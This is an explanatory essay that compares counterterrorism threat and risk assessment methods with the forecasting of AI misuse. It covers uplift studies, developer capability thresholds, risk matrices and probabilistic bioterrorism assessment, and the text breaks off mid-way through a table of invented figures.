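# What counterterrorism threat assessment offers AI misuse forecasting, and what it distorts

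## What a threat assessment is and what an AI misuse forecast needs

A threat assessment is a judgement about who might carry out a deliberate attack, what they could do and whether they intend to do it. Police forces, intelligence services and the operators of airports and water plants use these assessments to decide where to put guards and money. An AI misuse forecast is a newer kind of estimate of how likely people are to use an AI system to cause deliberate harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Both concern rare attacks that the attackers try to hide, so AI forecasters have good reason to study how counterterrorism analysts work. But the two groups start with different information, which limits what one can borrow from the other.

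### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

Security analysts distinguish threat from risk, although the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. In its official glossary, the *DHS Risk Lexicon*, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2010) treats the threat of a deliberate attack, when calculating risk, as the likelihood that an adversary attempts it. That likelihood depends on the adversary's intent and capability. In this vocabulary, a group that wants to attack but lacks the means is an adversary but not yet a threat. Analysts do not consider the target's weaknesses or the possible damage at this stage.

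Vulnerability is any feature of a building, network or routine that leaves it open to attack. Expressed as a number, it is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. Consequence is the effect of the attack, which analysts commonly measure in lives, money, lost ability to do a job and psychological harm. Risk combines all of these into the potential for an unwanted outcome, judged by how likely it is and how bad it would be.

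Drinking water is a convenient example because US law requires water systems to carry out threat assessments. Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act directs the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to give them baseline information on malevolent acts that could disrupt the supply or endanger public health. The Piedmont Triad Regional Water Authority in North Carolina describes risk in its assessment as a function of threat likelihood, vulnerability and consequence (PTRWA, 2025).

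Suppose that analysts at such a plant expect somebody to break in and tamper with the treatment chemicals about once in a hundred years, or 0.01 attempts a year. That is the threat. The intruder has to get past the staff and past the security equipment. DHS works through a case with these two layers, in which the staff fail to stop an attack one time in ten and the equipment fails three times in ten. If the two failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of attempts succeed, and that is the vulnerability. Let a successful attack cost $20 million. The expected harm, meaning the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success, is then:

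0.01 × 0.03 × $20 million = $6,000 a year

The first of these numbers is the weakest. Engineers can test an alarm and accountants can estimate the cost of a shutdown, but nobody can run a trial to find out how often people will attack. EPA publishes default threat likelihoods for plants with nothing better to go on, and these seem to have changed for this reason. In 2021 the agency raised the default for cyberattacks on business and process-control systems to 1.0, so a plant that accepts the default assumes an attempt will happen and concentrates on its own defences. *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2024) then replaced most of the single figures with order-of-magnitude ranges. In the example above, a range from 0.01 to 0.1 attempts a year would put the expected harm between $6,000 and $60,000. The same revision dropped accidental contamination from the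 list of malevolent acts, since an accident has no attacker.

Multiplying the parts is a simplification. The US National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that treating risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence is "philosophically suitable" for breaking it into parts. This leaves open which function to use. Multiplication works only if analysts can estimate each part independently of the others, and with human attackers they often cannot. DHS notes that the probability of a deliberate act may depend on its consequences. For example, a terrorist may pick the water plant because the damage would be large.

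### Who makes the assessments, and for what decisions

The most public product of threat assessment is the national alert level. In the United Kingdom, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) sets it on a five-step scale from low, where an attack is highly unlikely, to critical, where one is highly likely in the near future. JTAC considers factors including the available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities and intentions, and the timescale, according to ProtectUK's *Current terrorism threat level*, a page of police advice for the public and businesses.

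On 30 April 2026 JTAC raised the level from substantial to severe. The government's announcement, *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), explained that severe means an attack is highly likely in the next six months. Stating the period is useful because a likelihood without one is hard to check afterwards. The change came a day after a stabbing in Golders Green in north London, but it was not solely a response to that attack. *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) also cited a longer rise in the Islamist and extreme right-wing threat from individuals and small groups based in the country. In *UK National Threat Level*, a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the Security Minister stressed that JTAC reaches its judgement independently (Jarvis, 2026).

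An alert level covers only the threat. The manager of a concert hall still has to assess the hall's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack. Police guidance such as ProtectUK's *Understanding terrorist threats* is meant to help organisations find weaknesses that terrorists could exploit and understand the potential impact. The manager then decides on protective measures, such as bag searches or vehicle barriers.

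Analysts who lack a precise threat figure can still judge whether a security measure is worth its cost, using what DHS calls break-even analysis. Suppose the water plant could halve its vulnerability, from 0.03 to 0.015, with sensors that cost $30,000 a year. Each attempt would then do $300,000 less damage on average (0.015 × $20 million), so the sensors pay for themselves if attempts come at least once in ten years. The managers only need to judge whether attempts are more or less frequent than that. The estimate of one in a hundred years is well below the threshold, which suggests the sensors aren't worth buying. Governments face the same kind of choice when they divide scarce counterterrorism money between groups and regions, and *From the Editors*, in West Point's terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, calls measuring risk increasingly important for that reason.

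### Uplift and the counterfactual

Forecasts of AI misuse also inform decisions. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI list three that depend partly on fears of misuse: how openly a company should release a model, how strictly governments should regulate AI, and whether developers should stop building more capable systems. *The PPOu Framework* (2024), their paper, proposes a way to gather the evidence, much of which depends on a comparison missing from early warnings about AI.

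In June 2023 Soice and colleagues described an exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a chatbot to look for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The chatbot suggested four and gave instructions for making them. Policymakers and the press took notice, but the exercise did not test whether the chatbot was any better than Google. Goldstein and Sastry argue that conclusions about biological risk were therefore premature. They say that later work by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, which did make that comparison, gave a messier picture.

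The missing comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what the same person would have managed without the AI. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance due to AI, compared with using other available tools. If 12 of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory task with a chatbot's help, and 10 of 100 would have completed it with a search engine and textbooks, the uplift is 2 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 12 successes might credit the chatbot with all of them. Nobody can attempt a task for the first time both with and without help, so an uplift study compares two groups, one with AI and one without.

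The answer depends heavily on which other tools count as available. For cyberattacks, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing an AI system with specialised software (such as fuzzers, which feed automatically generated inputs to other programs to expose flaws), with a single person using that software, or with a large team of people and machines. Earlier AI models may belong on the list as well, but comparing a new model only with its predecessor can mislead even an honest developer. If each new model offers only a little more help than the last, every such test will find little uplift, while the uplift over a search engine keeps growing. The comparison with the predecessor helps a developer decide whether to release the new model, while the comparison with a search engine helps estimate how much more dangerous the world has become since such models first appeared.

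### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Uplift is one piece of evidence among several. Goldstein and Sastry evaluate a particular misuse of a system by its plausibility (whether the system can do it at all), performance (how well the system does it) and observed use (whether people actually use the system that way).

Testers usually establish plausibility by red-teaming, which means acting as a hostile user and trying to get a harmful result out of the system, and one success is enough. They may not even need to produce the harmful thing itself, since a model that can design new harmless chemicals could plausibly design dangerous ones. Goldstein and Sastry also recommend a safety margin, so testers may count a misuse as plausible if the model falls just short and extra training or better tools could close the gap. A negative result is much harder to trust. Models have done better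 on a task simply because the prompt began by telling them to take a deep breath, so a failed test may only mean that the testers had not found the right prompt. The framework's name for this is the capability elicitation problem.

An AI system that succeeds once at a harmful task is not necessarily useful to an attacker. Performance covers quality, reliability, cost and ease of use as well as uplift, because a criminal has little reason to pay for an expensive, unreliable system that writes malware no better than what is already on sale. Researchers measure performance with written tests, experiments and cost models. In one field experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often, so someone who wanted to fake public opinion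 could use a model to do it. Few misuses can be tested this realistically. Researchers cannot give a new model to a Russian propaganda agency to see what happens, and they certainly cannot release a pathogen, so they have to rely on indirect evidence for the gravest harms.

Observed use is the most direct evidence. Companies can monitor their customers' requests, journalists and independent investigators can follow criminal forums, and researchers can collect incidents in databases. Goldstein and Sastry advise looking at what a model is used for, who uses it and how often. In their hypothetical example, testers fear that terrorists will use a language model to devise a chemical weapon. The terrorists might instead use it to choose the time and place of an ordinary attack, while a state with little chemical expertise asks about the weapon. A single question about the weapon from one person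 would also mean something very different from repeated questions from dozens of groups.

Something close to the first half of that case has since happened. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, disclosed that it had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), McCallum worried most about terrorists using AI to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. The known cases involve different uses from the one he fears most, but that doesn't prove the fear is misplaced. Investigators miss many cases, the ones they miss may differ from the ones they catch, and people who had no use for last year's model may find a use for the next one.

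### Starting from the actor or from the tool

A counterterrorism analyst usually starts with a group that has a name, a history and some known members, and asks what it can do and what it wants. DHS's example of a threat assessment is a report on the capabilities of terrorist organisations to threaten particular sectors of infrastructure. AI fits into this routine fairly easily, as one more tool for a threat actor, meaning a person, group or state that might attack. Michael Varga, a former counterintelligence agent, argues in HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* that even when threat actors use AI, the work is still to identify them, understand their networks and disrupt their plans.

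Varga also thinks the routine can miss a person whose grievance hardens over months of conversation with a chatbot, because there may be no recruiter or network to intercept. Varga sells software for detecting such cases and gives no figures for how often they occur, so the claim needs some caution. Still, the British government also pointed to individuals and small groups when it explained the 2026 rise. Starting from known actors works least well for lone actors, who attack alone or in very small groups without direction from an organisation or state.

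An AI evaluator has the opposite problem, because the evaluator can test the tool for months but has no list of suspects. By late 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models that anyone can download and run where the developer can't see them are only some months behind. Almost all users are harmless, and the tests do not show who the others are or what they want.

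Guesses about who will misuse a technology have been wrong before. In the 1980s, according to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts worried that if encryption source code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. The analysts had identified the right technology, but a defence against Soviet intrusion would have done little about the criminals.

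The number of successes a chatbot adds depends on how many people attempt the task as well as on the uplift. The imaginary chatbot raises a novice's chance of success from 10 to 12 percent. If five novices a year attempt the task with harmful intent, it adds 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. If nobody attempts it, the chatbot adds none. If the chatbot's existence leads fifty more people a year to try, it adds six successes a year. An uplift study can supply the 2-point increase, which is the same in all three cases, but the number of attempts has to come from another source.

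Counterterrorism analysts use three families of methods to assess threats. In capability and intent scoring, they rate each actor on what it can do and what it wants, then combine the ratings to rank the threats. In red-cell analysis, a small team thinks as the adversary would and proposes how that adversary might attack. This differs from red-teaming a model, where testers probe software. In rare-event estimation, statisticians start with the base rate, or how often comparable attacks have happened, and work out how strong a conclusion a short or empty record can support.

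## How capability and intent are scored

The simplest way to score a threat is to rate an actor's capability, rate its intent and multiply the two. The idea goes back at least to the political scientist J. David Singer, whose 1958 article *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* put it as a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer was writing about the arms race, and the formula describes how governments see one another. A government takes a rival's weapons as a sign of hostility and buys more of its own, which the rival then interprets in the same way. So in Singer's account the estimates of capability and intent influence each other, even though they are separate terms in the formula.

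Multiplying capability by intent is attractive because the threat score is zero if either rating is zero. France has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, but American officials don't treat France as a threat because it has no wish to use them that way. Adding the two ratings would still give France a substantial score. Multiplication loses this advantage on scales that start at 1, as many official scales do, because neither rating can bring the score to zero.

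Capability and intent also appear in National Security Memorandum 13 (NSM-13), the Biden administration's central counterterrorism strategy document. NSM-13 treats terrorism risk as a function of three things: threat, which it defines as terrorists' intent and capability; the exposure of Americans and their facilities abroad; and how willing and able foreign governments are to deal with terrorists on their own soil. Under the memorandum, an interagency group met every quarter to update priorities as the risk shifted. Each department still needs its own way of turning these judgements into a ranking.

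### The Pentagon's sixteen-point scale

The Joint Staff first published the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology (JRAM) in 2016 to give the US armed forces a common vocabulary for risk. The JRAM defines risk by the probability and consequence of a harmful event. One part of the Defense Department uses this definition to express risk as a number.

Experienced practitioners fill in two surveys, one about the threat and one about the operations against it. Analysts subtract the operations result from the threat result and put the difference into one of four categories. These range from category 1, where the pressure on the group exceeds the threat it poses, to category 4, where the threat overwhelms the pressure or nothing is holding the group back. The category number is the likelihood score. The analysts then rate the consequence from 1 (minor) to 4 (extreme) and multiply the two scores. The product,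 between 1 and 16, corresponds to a low, moderate, significant or high risk.

The likelihood score has no time period attached, so a commander cannot tell from a 4 whether to expect an attack this month or this decade. The consequence score is a bigger problem. Its example of a 1 is the 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which killed 17 sailors. The American withdrawal from Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks is a 2, the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a 3, and an existential threat, such as a large-scale attack with weapons of mass destruction, is a 4. The September 11 attacks killed about 175 times as many people as the Cole bombing and led to two wars, but they score only three times as high.

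A Cole-sized attack with the highest likelihood scores 4 × 1 = 4, and an existential attack with the lowest likelihood scores 1 × 4 = 4. Suppose the first happens every year and kills 17 people, while the second has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten million. The two have the same score, but the expected deaths are 17 a year for the first and 10,000 a year for the second.

Multiplying the scores is still wrong if each step on the scales represents a tenfold increase. A likelihood of 1 with a consequence of 4 would then mean the same expected loss as a likelihood of 2 with a consequence of 3, but the products are 4 and 6. The analysts ought to add the scores instead, which gives 5 in both cases.

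### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

The JRAM score is a form of risk matrix, a grid that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into a risk level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such grids can put risks in the wrong order.

Take a grid with two rows and two columns, in which probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and the line between low and high is at 0.5. A risk that is low on both counts goes in the low cell, a risk that is high on both goes in the high cell, and the two remaining cells are medium. Now suppose that likelier attacks do less damage, so that severity = 0.75 − probability. Compare two risks:

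- Probability 0.1, severity 0.65: medium, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065.
- Probability 0.37, severity 0.38: low, with an expected loss of 0.37 × 0.38 ≈ 0.14.

A manager who trusts the grid will deal first with the risk that is less than half as large. The grid misranks the other risks on this line too. The low cell contains the risks with probabilities from 0.25 to 0.5, whose expected losses lie between 0.125 and about 0.141. All the other risks on the line are rated medium and have expected losses below 0.125. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low one, so the manager would do better to choose between them at random.

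Risk ratings are less reliable when probability and severity move in opposite directions. If the two vary independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, a random medium risk is larger than a random low one about 83 percent of the time. In terrorism they tend to move in opposite directions, since small attacks are common and very large ones are rare.

Cox also worked out rules for building a matrix in which every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one. No top-category cell may share an edge with a bottom-category cell. Top-category cells also may not lie in the lowest-probability column, because that column includes risks with almost no chance of happening. A matrix that follows these rules can never give rare catastrophes its highest rating, which is awkward for anyone worried about them.

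A matrix can still be useful for a first sort. A planner with two hundred conceivable attacks and a week to consider them can set aside those that are plainly both unlikely and minor, then estimate the rest properly. The matrix can also show experts where they disagree. If five of them rate the likelihood of an attack by the same group at 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4, a commander learns more from the split than from the average of 2.4. The JRAM describes risk appraisal as "fundamentally a qualitative process" that informs the commander's judgement.

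The defence analyst Michael Mazarr complains that in practice a colour-coded verdict such as "moderate risk" lets leaders stop thinking about the guesses and close calls behind it. The remedy is to keep the individual ratings and the reasons for them next to the colour. This helps less with an objection from the terrorism researcher Kim Cragin, who thinks the JRAM works poorly for risks as dynamic as terrorism. A coup or a successful raid can make last quarter's ratings obsolete, even if the reasons for them were carefully recorded.

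### Two errors about intent

Better arithmetic would not have helped with the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the group's Yemen branch, sent a man onto a flight to Detroit with explosives in his underwear. The bomb failed to go off properly, and people on board overpowered him. American agencies already knew AQAP was capable. Four months earlier it had nearly killed Saudi Arabia's counterterrorism chief with a concealed bomb.

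Analysts underrated AQAP's intent to strike the United States itself. A Senate committee found in 2010 that they had focused on the danger to American interests in Yemen. One government expert later blamed assumptions about how the group operated, and another thought the agencies had seen the important signs but given them too little weight. A single intent score would have hidden this mistake, because AQAP was obviously hostile and the open question was whom it meant to attack and where. An intent rating should therefore specify a target.

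Al-Qaeda's interest in unconventional weapons shows the opposite danger. Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty, and before the September 11 attacks the organisation recruited scientists and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan to work on anthrax. As far as investigators could establish, it never obtained a strain suitable for a weapon. But a presidential commission found in 2005 that the biological programme had got further than analysts had believed before the war in Afghanistan.

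Still, terrorists' intent to use weapons of mass destruction far exceeded their capability, and anyone who treated that intent as a forecast was wrong. In December 2008 a commission created by Congress judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It relied partly on evidence of terrorists' interest in these weapons. No terrorist group carried out a mass-casualty biological or nuclear attack in those years.

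An analyst in 2009 using a four-point scale might have given AQAP a 4 for capability and a 1 for intent to attack the American homeland, and al-Qaeda's anthrax project a 1 for capability and a 4 for intent. Multiplying the two scores gives 4 in both cases, but analysts should watch AQAP for signs that it has changed its targets, and the anthrax project for anything that could supply the missing skill, which might include an AI model.

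### What AI developers' thresholds measure

AI developers score mainly by capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Three documents set out the thresholds of the leading American companies. The present version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. As of August 2026, OpenAI was still applying the categories in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

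| Developer | Biological and chemical threshold | Cyber threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon; separately, a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop a novel one | None | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, "High" level | Meaningful help for novices to create a known threat | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | For biological and chemical threats, the tools available in 2021 |
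| Google DeepMind | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by what a model can do, or what it enables a certain kind of person to do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from the higher level, Critical, which could open unprecedented ones. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under a capability threshold, that possibility is enough to raise the alarm, whether or not anyone is planning an attack.

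Only Google DeepMind defines its threshold in terms of expected harm, which in principle depends on the number of attackers as well as the model's abilities. In practice, its staff identify the main routes to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need for each, then test for those capabilities. The definition gives no figure for the number of attempts or for the harm that counts as severe. The company considers evidence about attackers later, when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Safeguards have to be stronger if past data suggest that many people try to misuse models at this level, and can be weaker if few do.

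Anthropic's policy mixes the two differently. Its thresholds concern capability, but once a model crosses the first, the policy recommends that the developer make a strong argument about likelihood, namely that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier 2026 version of the policy, points out that this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not unconditionally commit to follow alone. Anthropic does commit to maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

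Different definitions can lead to different decisions about the same model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. That might happen if the model can break into a company's network but costs more to run than most criminals could hope to steal. The paper puts the thresholds on a common scale by calculating the expected harm from each type of attack and subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI.

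This would be a better basis for comparing dangers if the numbers existed. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues can start from estimates of the total damage, but they chose many of the other values themselves for illustration. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold. They suggest using expected harm to help set capability thresholds, and basing the decision whether to release a model on a fuller assessment.

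That division of labour seems sensible, because developers can test a capability before release, when they know almost nothing about who will misuse the model. Relying on a capability threshold alone in effect means assuming that somebody will try, much as EPA does with its default of 1.0 for cyberattacks on water plants. That assumption is reasonable for deciding when to examine a model more closely, but it can't be used to decide whether a dangerous biology model deserves more of the safety budget than a model that helps millions of fraudsters a little.

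### Describing the attacker

Even a capability threshold needs a description of the attacker, since "significant help" for a student may be no help to a professor. Most developers describe the attacker loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers. The company Magic is unusually specific about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining the terms, and some describe no attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have mostly published nothing on the subject, although they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

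Zhang proposes that developers describe a threat actor by six attributes before they test a model:

- technical sophistication, meaning skill with AI systems
- prior knowledge of the dangerous field
- organisational capacity
- equipment and other infrastructure
- money
- time

Each attribute has four or five tiers. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and Zhang checked them against the costs of real attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

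Two invented profiles show why the detail matters. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, has months to spare and can use a university laboratory, but has little money and only basic skill with AI. The other is a criminal gang of five with more money and better AI skills, but little knowledge of its targets and only days to act. A vague policy might class both as "moderately capable". To test how dangerous the model would be in the graduate's hands, Zhang would give planning tasks to people who already know biology. For the gang, Zhang would measure how well the model fills gaps in knowledge over several sessions. If two companies specify the six attributes, outsiders can at least tell whether their tests concern the same kind of attacker.

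The scheme also avoids the JRAM's mistake, because Zhang keeps the six tiers separate instead of multiplying them into one score. It is weaker as a guide to real attackers. The time tiers combine how long terrorists planned their attacks with how long hackers stayed inside a network undetected, and Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation. The records also describe attackers who mostly worked without AI. If a model can do the work of several assistants, a lone attacker may be able to do what once took an organisation, and the organisational tier will understate the danger.

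The larger gap is that the scheme doesn't rate intent. All six attributes are capacities, and the graduate's radicalism and the gang's greed appear only in the written descriptions. The tiers allow 12,500 possible profiles, but nothing in the scheme indicates which of them correspond to people who want to attack, or how many such people there are. The scheme can make an uplift study more realistic, but the judgement about which attackers matter most has to come from outside it.

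### When an easier method attracts more attempts

Suppose an analyst does have an intent score and wants to combine it with the results of a capability test. A group scores 2 for capability and 2 for intent to use a certain weapon, and the analyst multiplies them to get 4. A new AI model raises the group's capability to 3, so the analyst reports a 6. But some members had dismissed the weapon as too difficult, and now that it looks feasible they want to try it. This raises the group's intent to 3 as well, so the score should be 9. The analyst's mistake is to multiply a capability score from after the model's release by an intent score from before it.

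There is some evidence that attackers think this way. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the organisation had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were easy to make. That belief helped create al-Qaeda's interest in the weapons, although they were not easy for al-Qaeda to make.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider the same link for AI. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably make attempts at catastrophic terrorism both more frequent and more likely to succeed. Better advice improves a plan's chance of working and lets people attempt attacks they could not have planned alone. They are less sure about severity, because physical obstacles to carrying out an attack remain. They estimate only the direction of each change and warn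 readers not to infer that the effects are large. But even modest increases in attempts and success rate compound. If each rises by half and severity stays the same, expected harm rises by 125 percent, while an analyst who updates only the success rate will report a rise of 50 percent.

Scoring capability and intent separately can also hide whether the same people have both. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 could carry out a certain attack and 10 would like to. If the two traits are unrelated, on average one person has both. If the skilled people all have careers they value, there may be nobody with both, even though the totals are still 100 and 10. An AI model that gave all 1,000 people the necessary skill would then raise the number with both from zero to ten, without changing anyone's intent.

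## Attackers who adapt to defences

More people may attempt an attack if it becomes easier, and attackers may switch to a different one if it becomes harder. One widely used method of calculating risk handles this switching badly because engineers developed it for machinery, which doesn't react to being protected.

### From reactors to bioterrorism

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the risk of accidents too rare to count. The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 reactor safety study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, laid the foundations of the method. Engineers draw an event tree, which starts from a fault and branches at each point where a further failure may or may not occur. The probability of each branch depends on what has happened before it. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the backup cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then leaks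 one time in 10. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million per year. The engineers multiply this by the damage, do the same for every other path, and add up the results.

A 2004 presidential directive ordered DHS to assess biological threats every two years. For the first assessment, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006, DHS and its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to rank 28 biological agents by expected deaths. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008), part of a review that DHS had requested, describes an event tree with 17 stages. At five of them, the authorities have a chance to detect or stop the attack. At the other 12, the terrorists make a choice, such as which target or agent to use. Experts assigned a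 probability to each option, as they would to a possible equipment failure.

The tree's largest branch, for a single agent, contained 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more.

### The review and the rebuttal

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. Its main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' choices as chance events. DHS had used the probability of terrorists choosing a certain attack as an input, but the reviewers argued that it should be a result of the analysis. If scientists discovered that one of the agents was ten times deadlier than they had thought, the expected deaths in the assessment would rise, but the probability of terrorists choosing that agent would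 stay the same.

Five of the reviewers made the point more bluntly in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined using the method before the September 11 attacks. Experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This version is less convincing, because any detailed plot looks improbable in advance. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) therefore adds up the risk from all the paths, and the total can be large even if each path contributes very little. The more serious problem is that the probabilities stay fixed when the defences change.

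In a long rebuttal to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said its experts had considered terrorists' aims and past behaviour when they estimated the probabilities. It also thought the reviewers' alternative was unrealistic because it assumed that terrorists always know which early choices will eventually cause the most deaths. DHS said that even the US government could not always predict this after a decade of sophisticated modelling. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the objection. Experts can estimate what terrorists will do against the defences the experts have in mind, while DHS wanted the assessment to guide changes to those defences.

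The reviewers also found mistakes in the mathematics. One concerned the number of attacks a group carries out before the authorities stop it. If the first attack has succeeded and each further one succeeds with probability λ, the expected total is:

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

For λ = 0.9, this gives 10 attacks. The formula in the assessment, 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², gives only 1.25, and a later attempt to correct it gave 91. DHS accepted that this was an error but denied the others. It maintained that the error hadn't affected the results, because the assessment reported each agent's share of total risk, and a wrong multiplier applied equally to every agent cancels out.

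The reviewers also disliked the use of shares. If new detectors cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, each agent's share would stay the same. DHS answered that White House officials had asked for relative risks. Shares can help officials prioritise agents, but they can't show whether biodefence as a whole needs more money.

Finally, the National Research Council objected to modelling in more detail than the data could support. For instance, the analysts needed figures to model the spread of a contagious disease that nobody had measured for many of the agents. DHS replied that the reviewers had mostly examined a model planned for 2008. The 2006 assessment had used that kind of model for only six of the 28 agents, with data on infectious diseases from more than 2,800 articles.

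The two sides also disagreed about how experts should express uncertainty. DHS had asked for a range of possible probabilities at each branch, but the reviewers showed that only the average affects the overall distribution of deaths. DHS still had a good reason to want the ranges, because they would show leaders how unsure the experts were and discourage them from trusting an exact ranking from 1 to 28.

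DHS pointed out that a simpler analysis in the same assessment had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. That offers some reassurance about the ranking, but the two methods could both be wrong about how terrorists would respond to a new defence. The dispute mattered beyond this assessment because DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than twenty such risk assessments, according to *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

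### Blocking one of two routes

A small example shows how much the attackers' response can matter. Suppose a group attempts one attack a year. It takes route A 80 percent of the time, with a 10 percent chance of success, and route B 20 percent of the time, with an 8 percent chance. The expected number of successes is:

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.096 a year

Now the defender blocks route A completely. If the group doesn't change its plans, only the 0.016 successes a year from route B remain, and the risk falls by 83 percent. But if the group takes route B every time, it succeeds 0.08 times a year, and the risk falls by only 17 percent. If it abandons half of its planned route A attempts and switches the other half to route B, the risk falls by 50 percent.

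Blocking only route B could slightly increase the expected number of successful attacks, from 0.096 to 0.10, because the group would take route A every time. Blocking both routes would prevent every attack. An analyst who considered the two measures separately might reject both, since blocking route A appears to do little and blocking route B appears to do harm.

Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic risk assessment in 2010, arguing that terrorism didn't need a different kind of probability because all probabilities depend on the analyst's current knowledge, whether they concern terrorists, earthquakes or reactors. Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that attackers act on their own knowledge, not the analyst's. Gerald Brown had helped review the 2006 assessment, and Cox had earlier proved that risk matrices can rate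 a smaller risk above a larger one.

In one of their examples, an attacker reads the defender's ranking of five attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, since the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, since they may be too difficult. The attacker chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker read it. An obvious reply is that governments keep such rankings secret.

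Secrecy doesn't help in another of their examples, where an attacker must choose between two ports. The defender can defend one port heavily or both lightly. An attack has a 30 percent chance of success at the northern port and 60 percent at the southern port. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended port, 200,000 at a lightly defended one and 100,000 at a heavily defended one.

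A conventional analysis predicts an attack on the southern port and recommends defending it heavily. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether the southern attack would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, and if not, the attacker tries the northern port. Heavy defences in the south save an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Light defences at both ports save an expected 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender estimated the chances of success correctly but did not account for what the attacker would learn.

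Past success rates can also mislead. In a further example from Brown and Cox, with invented figures, some attackers are well trained and others are not:

| Attackers | Successes with method X | Successes with method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
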